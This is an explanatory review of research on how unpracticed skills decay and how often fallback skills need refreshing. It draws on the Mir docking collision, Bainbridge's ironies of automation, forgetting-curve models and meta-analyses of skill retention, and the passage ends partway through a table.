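# How Fast Unpracticed Skills Decay and How Often Fallback Skills Must Be Practiced

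## What skill decay is and how it is measured

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill after a period without use. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1900s, and much of the later research comes from the military and medicine, where people often learn a procedure long before they need it. The same problem arises wherever a machine does the routine work and a person has to step in when it fails, as with airline pilots, reactor operators and programmers who review code written by AI. They must maintain a fallback skill, one they need only when the usual system breaks down or is withdrawn.

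A well-documented case occurred at the Russian space station Mir. Progress cargo ships normally docked with Mir automatically, guided by a Ukrainian radar system called Kurs. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* recounts that when Kurs became too expensive, the Russians turned to a manual system called Toru, in which a cosmonaut on the station steers the cargo ship by remote control while watching television pictures from its camera. On 25 June 1997, ground controllers had the commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, test Toru at long range with the radar switched off. He took control at six kilometres. The ship was closing at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5, and he could judge its speed only by the size of the station on a poor screen. He realised the danger at about 250 metres and braked for the last minute, but the ship struck the station and punctured the hull of one module.

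Tsibliyev had last practiced on the docking simulator four months earlier, before launch, because Mir had no Toru simulator on board. In *Collision in Space*, Stephen Ellis of NASA's Ames Research Center wrote that he may not have had enough recent practice for the conditions he faced. Yet he ranked among the best Toru operators, and *Operator's Reliability During Spacecraft Docking Training on Board Mir and ISS* (Johannes, Bronnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports that he had docked a Soyuz with Mir by hand earlier the same year.

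The gap in practice is only one possible cause, though. Tsibliyev had had two days of rest in four months and had slept badly for two weeks. Controllers had told him to save fuel. Some other cosmonauts who later tried a similar approach on simulators also missed or crashed, although in many of those runs the simulated ship was harder to handle than the real one. Docking experiments provide somewhat better evidence. *Performance Assessment in the PILOT Experiment On Board Space Stations* (Johannes, Salnitski and colleagues, 2016) reports preliminary findings from Mir that docking performance fell below the safety requirements after a break of about 90 days. On the International Space Station, where cosmonauts flew simulated dockings every month, the average score was 0.875, against 0.634 on Mir. But the International Space Station cosmonauts had also prepared more intensively before launch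 and used better simulator software, so monthly practice cannot explain the whole difference.

### Bainbridge's argument

The general problem was known well before the collision. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses it mainly in process plants, with examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving them to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. But operators kept up their skills by doing the daily work, so once a machine does that work, they lose the practice they need to take over well.

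Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade with disuse, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. An inexperienced operator makes it swing around the target. After long enough spent monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like a novice when he takes over. He has to wait to see what each action does, and if the plant misbehaves, he cannot easily tell whether it is faulty or he misjudged his last move. Each correction adds to his workload, and he is taking over when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

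Diagnosis suffers too. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they gain a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. She concluded that the systems that most rarely need a human may need the most spending on that human's training, which is awkward for anyone who automates to save on staff. She proposed a short spell of manual control in every shift or, failing that, a simulator.

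The argument is persuasive, but it is based on reasoning and a handful of studies, and it includes no figure for how fast the skills decay.

### The terms

*A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2025) defines skill decay as the drop in performance on acquired knowledge and skills after a period of nonuse. The retention interval is the time between the last practice and the test of what remains. *The Long-Term Retention of Knowledge and Skills* (Farr, 1986), a review for the US Department of Defense, used "decay" only to mean that unpracticed parts of a skill get harder to recall, so the term implies nothing about the brain.

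A procedural skill is knowing how to carry out an action, rather than knowing facts about it. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) limits the term to learned actions with a physical, non-verbal component, such as inserting a breathing tube but not reciting the steps. A cognitive skill consists mainly of recall, diagnosis, planning or judgment. Real takeovers require both. Tsibliyev worked the controllers by hand, but his most important error was in estimating speed. The distinction also limits how far the evidence applies to AI, because a person who checks an AI system's code relies almost entirely on cognitive skill, and Tatel's 1,352 results from 457 sources exclude purely cognitive skills.

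The acquisition gain is the improvement from the start to the end of initial training, and it provides a scale for measuring later loss. Relearning is the recovery of a decayed skill through new practice, which usually takes less time than learning it the first time.

### Putting a number on the loss

One study scores seconds, another errors, a third points in a game. To compare them, researchers divide the change in the average score by the spread of individual scores. The result is the standardized difference, or d:

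d = (average at the retention test − average at the end of training) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and "pooled" means it combines the spread at both tests. When higher scores are better, a negative d means a loss.

Arthur and colleagues trained 81 university students for five hours over two days on a computer simulation of an oil-rig disaster, in which players rescue survivors and shut valves in ten-minute missions. Playing alone, the students averaged 3.83 points before training and 141.48 at the end of it. When they returned after an average of 73 days, they averaged 86.25, a drop of 55.23 points. The standard deviations were 83.25 before the gap and 70.75 after it, which pool to about 77.3, so d is −55.23 ÷ 77.3, or −0.71.

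A seemingly moderate average loss of 0.71 standard deviations can more than double the number of people who are not fit to take over. Suppose the lowest unaided performance an employer can accept is one standard deviation below the trained average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16 people in 100 fall below that level at the end of training. If everyone's score then drops by 0.71 standard deviations, about 39 in 100 do.

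In the same data, the students gained 137.65 points during acquisition and lost 55.23 of them, or 40 percent of the gain. Calculated from standardized differences (d), the loss is only 31 percent of the gain, because almost every beginner scored near zero and that small spread inflates the d for the gain. So a claim that people lose half of what they learned within a certain number of months depends partly on how the loss was calculated.

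Two papers can also report very different losses from much the same data if they use different formulas for d. A retention study tests the same people twice, so the ideal formula would account for the correlation between the two sets of scores. Few studies report that correlation, so Tatel, like earlier reviewers, mostly used the formula for two separate groups. In his simulated data, when the two sets of scores correlated at 0.80, the separate-groups formula gave an average d of −1.07 and the formula for repeated tests gave −2.59.

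### Why the first attempt counts

The figure of 86.25 comes from the students' first solo mission after the gap. By their third, during the same two-hour visit, they averaged 162.10, higher than at the end of training. The third mission alone would have shown no decay. Averaging the first and third missions gives about 124 points, a loss of 17 instead of the 55 measured on the first mission.

The later missions measure relearning. Tatel describes an early experiment in which a psychologist named Swift practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Experiments of this kind found that people came back below their old level but recovered it faster than they had first reached it. The time needed to relearn may be what matters for an army reservist who has some weeks to prepare after a call-up, but it is of little use to someone who has a minute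 to avoid a cargo ship.

Even a first attempt after a gap can overstate how much skill a person has kept if it lasts long enough. Arthur and colleagues point out that tests of complex tasks run long, so people pick the task up again during the test, and complex skills may look more durable than they are. The students in their own experiment also played in teams of three. In ten of the teams, the first mission after the gap was a team mission, and the team score fell by 93 points from the end of training. In the other seventeen, each member first played one ten-minute mission alone, and the team score fell by only 35. This suggests that a brief warm-up can hide much of the loss, but there were few teams, and the solo mission was an unusually thorough warm-up because it made each player handle all three roles.

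In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature*, Ackerman and Tatel (2024) tested 150 people on four tasks, two of them air traffic control simulations. They also found that the apparent decay after a one-month gap depended on how they measured and analysed it, especially how they handled relearning. For an emergency skill, the cleanest comparison is between the last trial of training and the first trial after the gap, with no practice run in between.

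### Speed and accuracy

People can trade speed for accuracy. A nurse who has not set up a ventilator for six months may still get every connection right by taking twice as long, and a test that counts only mistakes will record no loss. Another nurse may keep up the old pace and make more errors. Tatel notes that when a score changes over time on a task that needs both speed and accuracy, it is hard to know whether the person's skill has changed or only how they balance the two. Instructions such as "avoid mistakes" or "work as fast as you can" can also affect that balance.

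Researchers therefore need to measure both accuracy and speed on the same attempt. Pooled results for the two also differ. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) estimates that half the gain made while learning a skill is lost after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. In an emergency, the situation often determines how fast people must work, and in those cases it makes sense to fix the time available and count the errors.

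### How fallback skills differ from the skills in most studies

In a typical experiment, a novice learns a skill over hours or days, then returns for a scheduled test. A fallback skill is harder to keep ready because it is needed without warning or a chance to warm up, and errors have serious consequences.

The person was also often an expert before the disuse began, and it is less clear how this difference affects decay. Farr judged the degree of original learning to be the most important influence on retention, which suggests that experts lose their skills more slowly than the students in most experiments. He also concluded that continuous control, such as tracking a moving target, survives better than step-by-step procedures. Both conclusions suggest that Tsibliyev should have retained his docking skill well. However, Bainbridge expected the finest parts of a skill to suffer most, and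 abnormal conditions require those parts, so an expert may still perform the ordinary version of a task well but fall short in an emergency. The Mir test was abnormal because its approach path differed from those of earlier dockings, and Tsibliyev had not recently trained on it.

### Other causes of a bad takeover

A person can also take over badly even when their skill is intact. One reason is that they have not been following the situation. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once on an automated plant lacks that feel, however recently they practised. Another reason is that people defer to the machine, missing problems it fails to flag and following its wrong advice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and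 Gan, 2026), which applies Bainbridge's concern to staff who check AI work, notes that this happens to experts too and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it.

Practice restores a decayed skill, but a person who has lost track of the situation needs a briefing, better displays or a few minutes to catch up. Deference to an aid calls for changing how the aid presents its advice and what its users must check themselves. On Mir the radar was off, so Tsibliyev had no machine to defer to. He was at the controls from six kilometres out, but he had no reading of distance or speed, and extra simulator sessions would have only partly made up for that.

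A test can separate the causes of poor performance by varying one thing at a time. For example, a reviewer who normally checks software changes with an AI tool could first work without it, after a full briefing. The number of planted errors they catch reflects their skill. If they repeat the test without the briefing, any further drop comes from not knowing the state of the project. In a third test, the reviewer gets the tool back, and the planted errors are ones it misses. If the reviewer now overlooks the kinds of errors they caught without it, they are deferring to the tool, and more practice at unaided review may do little to help.

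## Theories of forgetting and what they predict about practice

Psychologists have two classical explanations for the loss of unused skills. According to trace decay theory, each experience leaves a memory trace that weakens over time unless the person uses it. According to interference theory, the trace remains, but similar material learned earlier or later makes it harder to retrieve. For example, a nurse who trained on one ventilator and then spent six months using a different model might reach for the wrong control on the first, even if the memory of the original training had not faded.

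If skills fade only through decay, an employer can schedule refreshers based solely on the time since last practice. If interference matters too, a nurse who spends six months on another ward needs a refresher sooner than one who spends them on leave. People who back up a machine are rarely idle between takeovers. They watch it do their old task in its own way, and that similar experience could interfere with their memory of how to do the task themselves.

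Farr saw no reason why both explanations could not apply at once, and there is some evidence that elapsed time is not all that counts. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, had people memorise the days and hours of pairs of sporting events. Each sport followed a rule: the second skydiving event, for example, always came two days later and one hour earlier. People then practised recalling the examples or applying the rules, for up to 240 trials spread over as long as 400 days. The researchers modelled the strength of a memory as a sum, to which each past practice contributes an amount that shrinks with its age:

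strength = t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d)

Here t₁ is the time since the first practice, t₂ the time since the second, and so on, and d sets the speed of decay. The formula fitted the data once the researchers treated time as passing more slowly between sessions than during them. In one four-day experiment, a session of 32 rounds counted as 32 units of time, and the whole break until the next day's session counted as fewer than 10. One possible reason is that intervening events cause the forgetting, and fewer of them resemble the task once the session is over. The formula also explains why the first attempt after a break is poor. The most recent practices add the most strength, but their effect fades fastest, so strength is low after a break until a few new trials replace them.

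Although neither explanation divides a skill into stages, trace decay implies that a newly learned skill should fade fastest, because its traces have been used least. Interference implies the heaviest losses when someone must pick one fact out of several similar ones, which is also mostly a problem for beginners.

### From recall to automatic performance

The three-stage account, which starts from how people learn, makes that prediction directly. *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training* (Stothard and Nicholson, 2001), a review for the Australian Army, illustrates the stages with a psychologist learning to drive a manual car. At first he memorised where each gear was and recited the steps as he went. With practice he linked the steps, releasing the clutch as he pressed the accelerator, and the car stopped stalling. Eventually he could change gear while holding a conversation.

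Kim, Ritter and Koubek (2013), in *An Integrated Theory For Improved Skill Acquisition And Retention*, extended this account to forgetting, and Ritter, Baxter and colleagues (2010), in *Learning and Retention*, set out what it predicts. A skill that still depends on consciously recalled facts decays fastest, and forgetting one fact may leave the person unable to do the task at all. Once practice has turned some of the facts into habits, forgetting leads to mistakes and missed steps instead, and their frequency depends on how much the person still has to recall. A skill that has become automatic hardly decays, provided the task needs no new facts.

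This fits how well people retain continuous control skills. A review of skill retention by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes a 1962 experiment in which people learned a complex tracking task and came back after 1 to 24 months. They kept the skill very well, and their performance declined only after the fourteenth month. Soldiers, by contrast, tend to forget steps that the previous step does not prompt, including safety checks. Army trainers told Stothard and Nicholson that recruits could shoot, but not safely.

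This account predicts less protection for fallback skills, because routine work gives little practice in them. A fluent typist still hunts for rare symbols such as # and ^ after years of typing, having seldom used those keys. Similarly, Ritter and colleagues note that routine flying does not make pilots' emergency procedures automatic. They recommend training uncommon tasks until they are automatic too. Even then, pilots must remember some facts that change from flight to flight, such as radio frequencies.

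How fast each stage decays is much less certain. *Predicting Learning and Retention of a Complex Task Using a Cognitive Architecture* (Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter, 2021) compared the account with data from 30 people who did a 14-step spreadsheet task once a day for four days, then stopped for 6, 12 or 18 days. The researchers simulated the same schedule in ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. After a 12-day break, the simulation needed about 1,600 seconds to do the task, longer than the 1,300 it had needed as a beginner. The participants kept much more of the skill. The simulation came closest to their times when the researchers ran its clock between sessions at one twenty-fifth of real speed. The account therefore offers a plausible order in which skills fade, but it can't be used to schedule practice.

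### Exponential and power-law forgetting

For dates, researchers fit curves to test scores. Let R(t) be the share of the acquisition gain that remains after t months. Two common formulas are:

exponential: R(t) = e^(−kt)

power law: R(t) = (1 + t)^(−c)

Under exponential forgetting, a person loses the same fraction of their remaining skill every month. Under a power law, that fraction shrinks over time, so the loss is steep at first and then slow. Stothard and Nicholson point out that the simplest power law, t^(−c), where t is the time since training ended, is undefined at the moment training ends. Adding 1 to t fixes this.

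Suppose an employer tests a group once, six months after training, and finds that half the gain is left. Fitting each formula to that result gives k = 0.116 and c = 0.356, and the following shares at other dates:

| Months without practice | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 78% |
| 3 | 71% | 61% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 25% | 40% |

If the performance floor is 70 percent of the gain, the refresher is due at 3.1 months under the exponential curve and at 1.7 months under the power law. With a floor of 40 percent, it is due at 7.9 months under the exponential curve and at 12.1 months under the power law. The power law's date also depends on the unit of time. If the 1 in the power law stands for a day instead of a month, a curve through the same six-month result falls to 70 percent after two weeks.

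Stothard and Nicholson report that psychologists generally favour the power law because it fits forgetting data best, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. One reanalysis they describe, of 205 data sets, found that power, logarithmic and hyperbolic curves fitted equally well. Averaging across people can also produce what looks like a power law when no individual follows one. If half a group forgets quickly and half slowly, each along an exponential curve, the group's average falls steeply while the fast forgetters lose their skill and then levels off. Some researchers reanalysed their data to allow for this and still found that the power law fitted best.

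The experienced instructors Stothard and Nicholson consulted believed that soldiers lose more skill in the first two months than between the sixth and eighth months. Both curves in the table show this pattern, so the instructors' view doesn't help choose between them either. Testing people early would be more useful, because the curves differ by 11 percentage points at one month. A test near the date when performance is expected to fall below the floor also makes the choice of formula much less important.

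The choice of forgetting curve also affects estimates of training time. Stothard and Nicholson simulated a unit that starts training whenever proficiency drops below a minimum and stops when it reaches a maximum. With straight-line forgetting, keeping soldiers at a low standard took as much training time as keeping them at a high one. With exponential forgetting, doubling the standard more than doubled the training time. They had invented the curves for the demonstration, but an army that assumed the wrong one would misjudge how much training time a higher standard requires.

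### Spacing

These curves describe forgetting after practice stops, but how long a skill lasts also depends on how the practice was arranged. People remember more when they spread practice over time than when they do it all at once, which psychologists call the spacing effect. *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks* (2006), a meta-analysis of 317 experiments, found that the best gap between study sessions grows with the time until the test, though few of those experiments lasted longer than a day.

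Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, ran a much longer one with 1,354 people. Each person learned 32 obscure facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway), until they had recalled every one correctly. After a gap of up to 105 days they went through the list twice more, with the answers shown. They took the final test 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after that. Curves drawn through the recall scores gave these best gaps:

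| Time from review to final test | Best gap between study and review | Gap as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% |

The best gap between study and review gets longer as the test moves further away, but less than proportionally. With the same amount of study, people who reviewed the facts after the best of the gaps tested recalled 10, 59, 111 and 77 percent more at the four test dates than people who reviewed them immediately.

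Reviewing too early also lowers recall more than reviewing too late by the same number of days. For a test after 350 days, the equation that Cepeda and colleagues fitted to their results predicts the highest recall, about 19 percent, with a gap of 23 days before review. Reviewing 16 days earlier, after 7 days, lowers recall by about 4 percentage points, to 15 percent. Reviewing 82 days later, after 105 days, lowers it by 5 to 6 points, to 13 percent.

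These gaps are a poor guide to scheduling practice for a fallback skill, though. They produce the highest score on a known date, whereas a breakdown can happen on any day, including during the gap. An operator who must always be ready needs the first refresher before performance falls to the minimum acceptable level, even if a later one would produce a stronger memory after a year. One well-timed review is also not enough, because a score of 19 percent after a year would be useless in an emergency.

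Recalling facts about Norway is also very different from running a plant. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, tested spaced practice on a task closer to plant operation, a simulation of naval warfare. In the study, 192 people trained for about 17 hours and then stopped for eight weeks. Those who had spread out their practice retained more. Some participants watched recordings of good and bad play during the break, which helped them afterwards with situations they had not met in training.

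### Overlearning

Another way to make a skill last is overlearning, which means continuing to practise after first meeting the standard. In a meta-analysis, Driskell, Willis and Copper (1992) found that overlearning had a moderate benefit for retention, with a standardized difference of 0.753 for cognitive tasks. According to Stothard and Nicholson, the benefit appeared only with at least 50 percent extra practice (five more trials for someone who needed ten to pass) and increased with further practice. The benefit was smaller in studies that waited longer before testing people.

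Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention*, point out that most of the 11 cognitive studies tested people within a week and none waited longer than four weeks, so the meta-analysis could not show whether the benefit lasts beyond a month. They ran a longer study in which 130 students learned which countries ten cities were in. After a first look at the list, some students went through it 5 times and others 20 times. A week later, the students with more practice recalled 70 percent and the others 31 percent. After nine weeks the figures were 24 and 17 percent, so the gap had shrunk from 39 percentage points to 7. Even the smaller gap overstates the benefit of overlearning, because most of the students who stopped after five rounds had not yet got the whole list right once.

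*The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practice* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2006) reports a similar result for mathematics. Six extra problems in the same session had no effect one or four weeks later, but spreading the problems over time had a very large effect at four weeks.

These results can be reconciled with Farr's judgment that the degree of original learning matters most for retention, since Rohrer and colleagues accept that thorough mastery lasts. They object to drilling material past perfection in one sitting, because the extra time would do more good in a later session. Almost everyone knows the months of the year perfectly, for example, but few people learned them through such drilling. The three-stage account does suggest an exception for physical procedures, where extra repetitions might carry the skill into the automatic stage, but experiments with lists of cities cannot test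 this.

### The Predictive Performance Equation

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have combined the amount, spacing and recency of practice in one model, the Predictive Performance Equation. *Improving Predictive Accuracy of Models of Learning and Retention* (Collins, Sense and colleagues, 2020) gives its five formulas. The calculation below applies them to an operator who trains on two successive days and whose performance must stay above 70 percent. It measures time in days, counts each session as one exposure, and uses invented constants.

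It starts with the age of the practice, T, a weighted average of the time since each session:

T = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …, where wᵢ = tᵢ^(−x) ÷ (t₁^(−x) + t₂^(−x) + …)

The weights make recent sessions count for more. Sixty days after the second session, the sessions are 61 and 60 days old, and T is 60.5 when x = 0.6.

The decay rate, d, depends on the lags between successive sessions:

d = b + m × average of 1 ÷ ln(lag + e)

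Here e is the constant 2.718. The fraction is 0.76 for a lag of one day and 0.24 for a lag of 60 days, so wider spacing means slower decay. With b = 0.12 and m = 0.1, the operator's decay rate is 0.196.

The strength of the skill, M, then depends on the number of sessions, N, as well as their age:

M = N^0.1 × T^(−d) = 2^0.1 × 60.5^(−0.196) = 0.479

Finally, an S-shaped curve converts strength into expected performance:

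performance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((τ − M) ÷ s))

The constant τ is the strength at which performance is 50 percent, and s sets how sharply performance changes around that point. With τ = 0.395 and s = 0.1, predicted performance is 70 percent, which is the floor, so the operator needs a refresher on day 60.

The second refresher can wait longer than the first. After the first refresher, N is 3 instead of 2, and the 60-day lag lowers the decay rate from 0.196 to 0.170. The operator is still at 77 percent 60 days after the refresher and does not fall to the 70 percent floor until day 106. After the second refresher, the skill stays above the floor for about 135 days. If the operator had instead taken the third session the day after the initial course, the skill would have lasted only 73 days. So of the 46 days gained over the original 60-day interval, 13 come from the extra session and 33 from waiting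 60 days to take it.

Other constants would change the dates, but the intervals would still lengthen as long as wider spacing slows decay. Ritter and colleagues also conclude that the time between retraining sessions can increase with practice. But they warn that a person who has forgotten a fact the task requires can fail completely, however well they know the rest.

The model implies that an employer with a fixed number of practice runs would do better to spread them over more sessions. *Enhancing learning and retention through the distribution of practice repetitions* found, as the model predicts, that retention of facts depended strongly on the number of sessions in which people met an item, and not on how the repetitions were divided among those sessions.

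Researchers usually estimate b, m, τ and s from a person's own scores, but people have few scores for a fallback skill. To test how well the equation predicts from limited data, Collins and colleagues had 61 people learn 30 Japanese words, fitted the equation to the first session, and predicted recall in a second session up to 14 days later. The typical error in average recall was 11 to 25 percentage points when they fitted each word separately, but only 2 to 10 points when they used a person's results on all the words to inform the estimate for each one. This suggests that an employer could estimate how fast someone loses a rarely used skill partly from their record on related skills.

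Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark report that the equation has also held up in medical skills training. Some trials have since scheduled refreshers separately for each person. But Walsh, Gluck and colleagues acknowledge in *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models* (2018) that successful uses of spacing research in education and training are rare.

### Experts who have relearned a skill

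Most of these curves describe novices after a single course, which is their main weakness. Stothard and Nicholson call relearning a major gap in the research and suspect that the power law may not describe how experts forget at all. They built an alternative model in which each round of relearning strengthens the memory, so that later decay is slower and levels off higher. The model matched the intuition of experienced trainers, but Stothard and Nicholson had little data to test it on. Twenty years later, Tehranchi and colleagues noted that many retention curves still started from a single level of learning and that most of the supporting studies used simple tasks.

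The Predictive Performance Equation can give a figure for an expert, but nobody should rely on it, because the participants in the studies had far less practice than an expert. With the constants used above, the equation predicts that an operator who had done the job on a thousand successive days would stay above the floor for more than two and a half years without practice. Collins's participants had three sessions, and even Anderson's had at most 240 trials, on a task they had never seen.

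Forgetting curves measured in novices probably exaggerate how much an expert loses in the parts of a job they have done daily for years. The curves may be about right for emergency procedures, because a pilot with 10,000 hours may have practised a particular failure only four times, always in a simulator.

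## What the meta-analyses found

Theory suggests the order in which skills fade and the rough shape of the decay curve, but not the speed. Three reviews have tried to measure the speed by meta-analysis, which averages the standardized differences from many experiments and gives larger experiments more weight. All three found that people lose skill when they stop practising. Their estimates of the loss in the first weeks differ, and only the most recent review gives a rate per month.

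### The 1998 review

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and McNelly, 1998) is still the best-known review of the subject. It covers 189 results from 53 articles, on tasks that ranged from typewriting and a simulated Moon landing to mazes and lists of nonsense syllables. People lost almost no skill within a day of training, but after more than a year the loss was 1.40 standard deviations. These figures look like a curve that an employer could use to set a practice interval.

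The averages between those two points don't form a curve, though. Tatel reproduces these averages for 178 of the results, with slightly different endpoints. He also repeated the analysis on studies published up to 1998, keeping only skills with a physical component. The table shows the original averages beside his results for accuracy scores.

| Time without practice | 1998 review: results | 1998 review: d | Physical skills only: results | Physical skills only: d |
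|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | 0.02 | none | none |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 | 91 | −0.13 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 | 9 | −0.75 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 | 14 | −0.66 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 67 | −0.71 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 | 2 | −0.18 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 | 6 | −1.12 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 | 7 | −2.51 |

In the 1998 data, people tested within a week had lost 1.01 standard deviations, while those tested after one to three months had lost only 0.65. Skills don't come back by themselves, so the groups must differ in something besides time. Tatel suspects they had learned different kinds of tasks, since people may well forget nonsense syllables faster than a skill like CPR. When he included only physical skills, the loss in the first week shrank to 0.13, and the largest losses came after the longest gaps.

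The 1998 review also reported a fairly strong correlation of −0.51 between the length of the gap and the change in skill. The eight averages in the table have the same correlation with their order from shortest gap to longest. Without the first row, which covers three results from 45 people, that correlation is −0.07. The review is therefore good evidence that people lose skill after they stop practising, but very weak evidence that they lose more in a year than in a week.

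Its comparisons between kinds of task may be more useful. The average loss was 1.15 on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.02 and speed by 0.33. But these averages don't adjust for the length of the gap, so they would mislead if researchers had tested one kind of task after longer gaps than the other.

### Work-related training

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) covered only training relevant to organisations and laboratory studies designed to apply to it. A version appeared in 2013 as a chapter of *Individual and Team Skill Decay*. Across 111 results from 35 manuscripts, the average loss was 0.38, less than half the 0.95 in the 1998 review. The loss was 0.08 within a day and between 0.24 and 0.84 for longer gaps, again with no clear linear relation to time. Only eight articles appear in both, so the two reviews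 are nearly independent.

Tatel suggests that the losses may be smaller because Wang included fewer artificial tasks and fewer long gaps. The difference in gaps can't explain much, because the 1998 review found a loss of about one standard deviation within the first week, so removing its long gaps would hardly change its average. The choice of tasks probably matters more, which is encouraging for employers, since their staff do real tasks rather than artificial ones. Wang still has a serious limitation, which is that it had no results beyond 180 days and so can't show what happens to someone who practises once a year.

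Wang found the largest losses on tasks with moderate cognitive demands and minimal physical ones, and the smallest on tasks that were mostly physical. This broadly agrees with the 1998 comparison. But tasks with high cognitive demands and low physical ones showed a loss of only 0.35, about the average for the whole review. Checking an AI system's code probably belongs in that group.

### A loss per month

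Both older reviews sorted gaps into uneven groups, some a week wide and others several months, which made it hard to calculate the loss per month. Tatel had far more studies, many of them recent and from medicine and sport. He and his assistants screened 20,379 sources and used 457. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, includes 1,344 results from those sources and uses meta-regression to treat time as continuous.

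Meta-regression plots the change in skill against months without practice and finds the straight line that best fits the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It also allows for real differences in skill loss between studies, beyond those due to chance. Tatel fitted separate lines for accuracy, for speed, and for scores that mix the two. He left out gaps in practice of five and ten years because they were so much longer than the rest that they would have distorted the slope.

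| Measure | Gain in training (d) | Loss where the line starts (d) | Further loss per month (d) | Half the gain lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 6.5 months |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 13 months |
| Mixed | 2.47 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 11 months |

The half-loss times follow from the other columns. For accuracy, half the gain is 1.49 ÷ 2, or 0.745, and the calculation is:

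loss after t months = 0.25 + 0.08t

0.745 = 0.25 + 0.08t

t = 0.495 ÷ 0.08 = 6.2 months

The losses that Tatel lists for each date imply a slope closer to 0.078, which gives a half-loss time of 6.3 months. The remaining difference from the published 6.5 probably comes from small changes to the data before publication. The slope's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.10, which corresponds to half-loss times from about eight months down to five.

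The three measures aren't directly comparable. More than 80 percent of the mixed results come from medical and dental tasks, so the mixed line mostly reflects clinical procedures. Beginners may have started out worse at these procedures than at laboratory tasks, which would explain the larger gain in training. A larger gain takes longer to lose at the same monthly rate of loss.

The straight line starts at a loss of 0.25, or 17 percent of the accuracy gain, at the moment training ends. This probably reflects a fast drop over the first days that a straight line can't show, or a first attempt in any new session that is worse than the last attempt of a long one, rather than an instant loss of skill.

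That starting loss has a large effect on the half-loss time. Tatel separately analysed 71 results that he could not compute with his main formula. For accuracy, the loss in these results started at only 0.07 and grew by 0.07 a month, so half of the same 1.49 gain would be gone after 9.6 months instead of 6.3. Tatel suggests that these studies had averaged several attempts after the gap, so that relearning hid some of the initial loss. Only 39 of the 71 results were for accuracy, too few to be sure that their slope differed from zero. But the comparison suggests that people who must perform on the first attempt should plan for the shorter time of 6.3 months.

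Dividing one average by the other is also a problem because they describe different sets of studies. The gain comes from 560 accuracy results and the loss from 829. Beginners' scores can also be bunched together, which inflates the gain, as in the oil-rig experiment. If that is common, people lose half their gain in actual points in less than 6.5 months.

### Why a straight line?

Exponential and power-law models of forgetting both predict a steep loss at first that then levels off. Tatel tried curves, but they fitted the speed and mixed results no better than a straight line. They fitted the accuracy results better, but implied that people eventually improve the longer they go without practice. He judged this made no sense and kept the straight line.

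This is weak evidence that people forget in a straight line, because the data are poorly suited to showing a curve. Of the 493 gaps in the main data, nearly half were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months. Different gaps also come from different tasks. If researchers tested fragile skills after a few days and durable ones after a year, the combined data would show skills declining more slowly than any of them really did. To see the true shape, researchers would have to train people on one task and test separate groups after gaps of several lengths.

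The line also fails at long gaps. It predicts an accuracy loss of 2.12 standard deviations after two years, more than the 1.49 gained in training, so the average trainee would perform worse than before the course. A curve that levels off would avoid this. The line is most useful between about one month and one year, though few studies cover the later part of that range.

### Which skills fade more slowly

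Tatel also tested whether the slope depends on the task or on how researchers ran the study. Five factors had a statistically significant effect on the slope for accuracy: whether the task was real or made for the laboratory, how many steps it had, whether it required whole-body coordination, whether people had any chance to practise during the gap, and what instructions they received. The evidence that people retain whole-body tasks better is weak, because only five results for such tasks came from gaps of two months or longer. None of the five had a clear effect on the slope for speed, but there were fewer results for speed, and especially few from long gaps. Tatel calls the findings suggestive, and he tested enough combinations that one or two could have arisen by chance.

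His appendix contains the numbers for drawing a separate line for each group. For laboratory tasks, the accuracy line starts at a loss of 0.13 and falls by 0.16 a month. For real-world tasks, the starting loss is 0.20 larger, at 0.33, and the monthly loss is 0.11 smaller, at 0.05. The other lines in the table come from the same calculation, using his rounded figures.

| Group | Loss where the line starts | Loss per month | Total at 1 month | Total at 6 months | Total at 12 months |
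|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 2.05 |
| Real-world tasks | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
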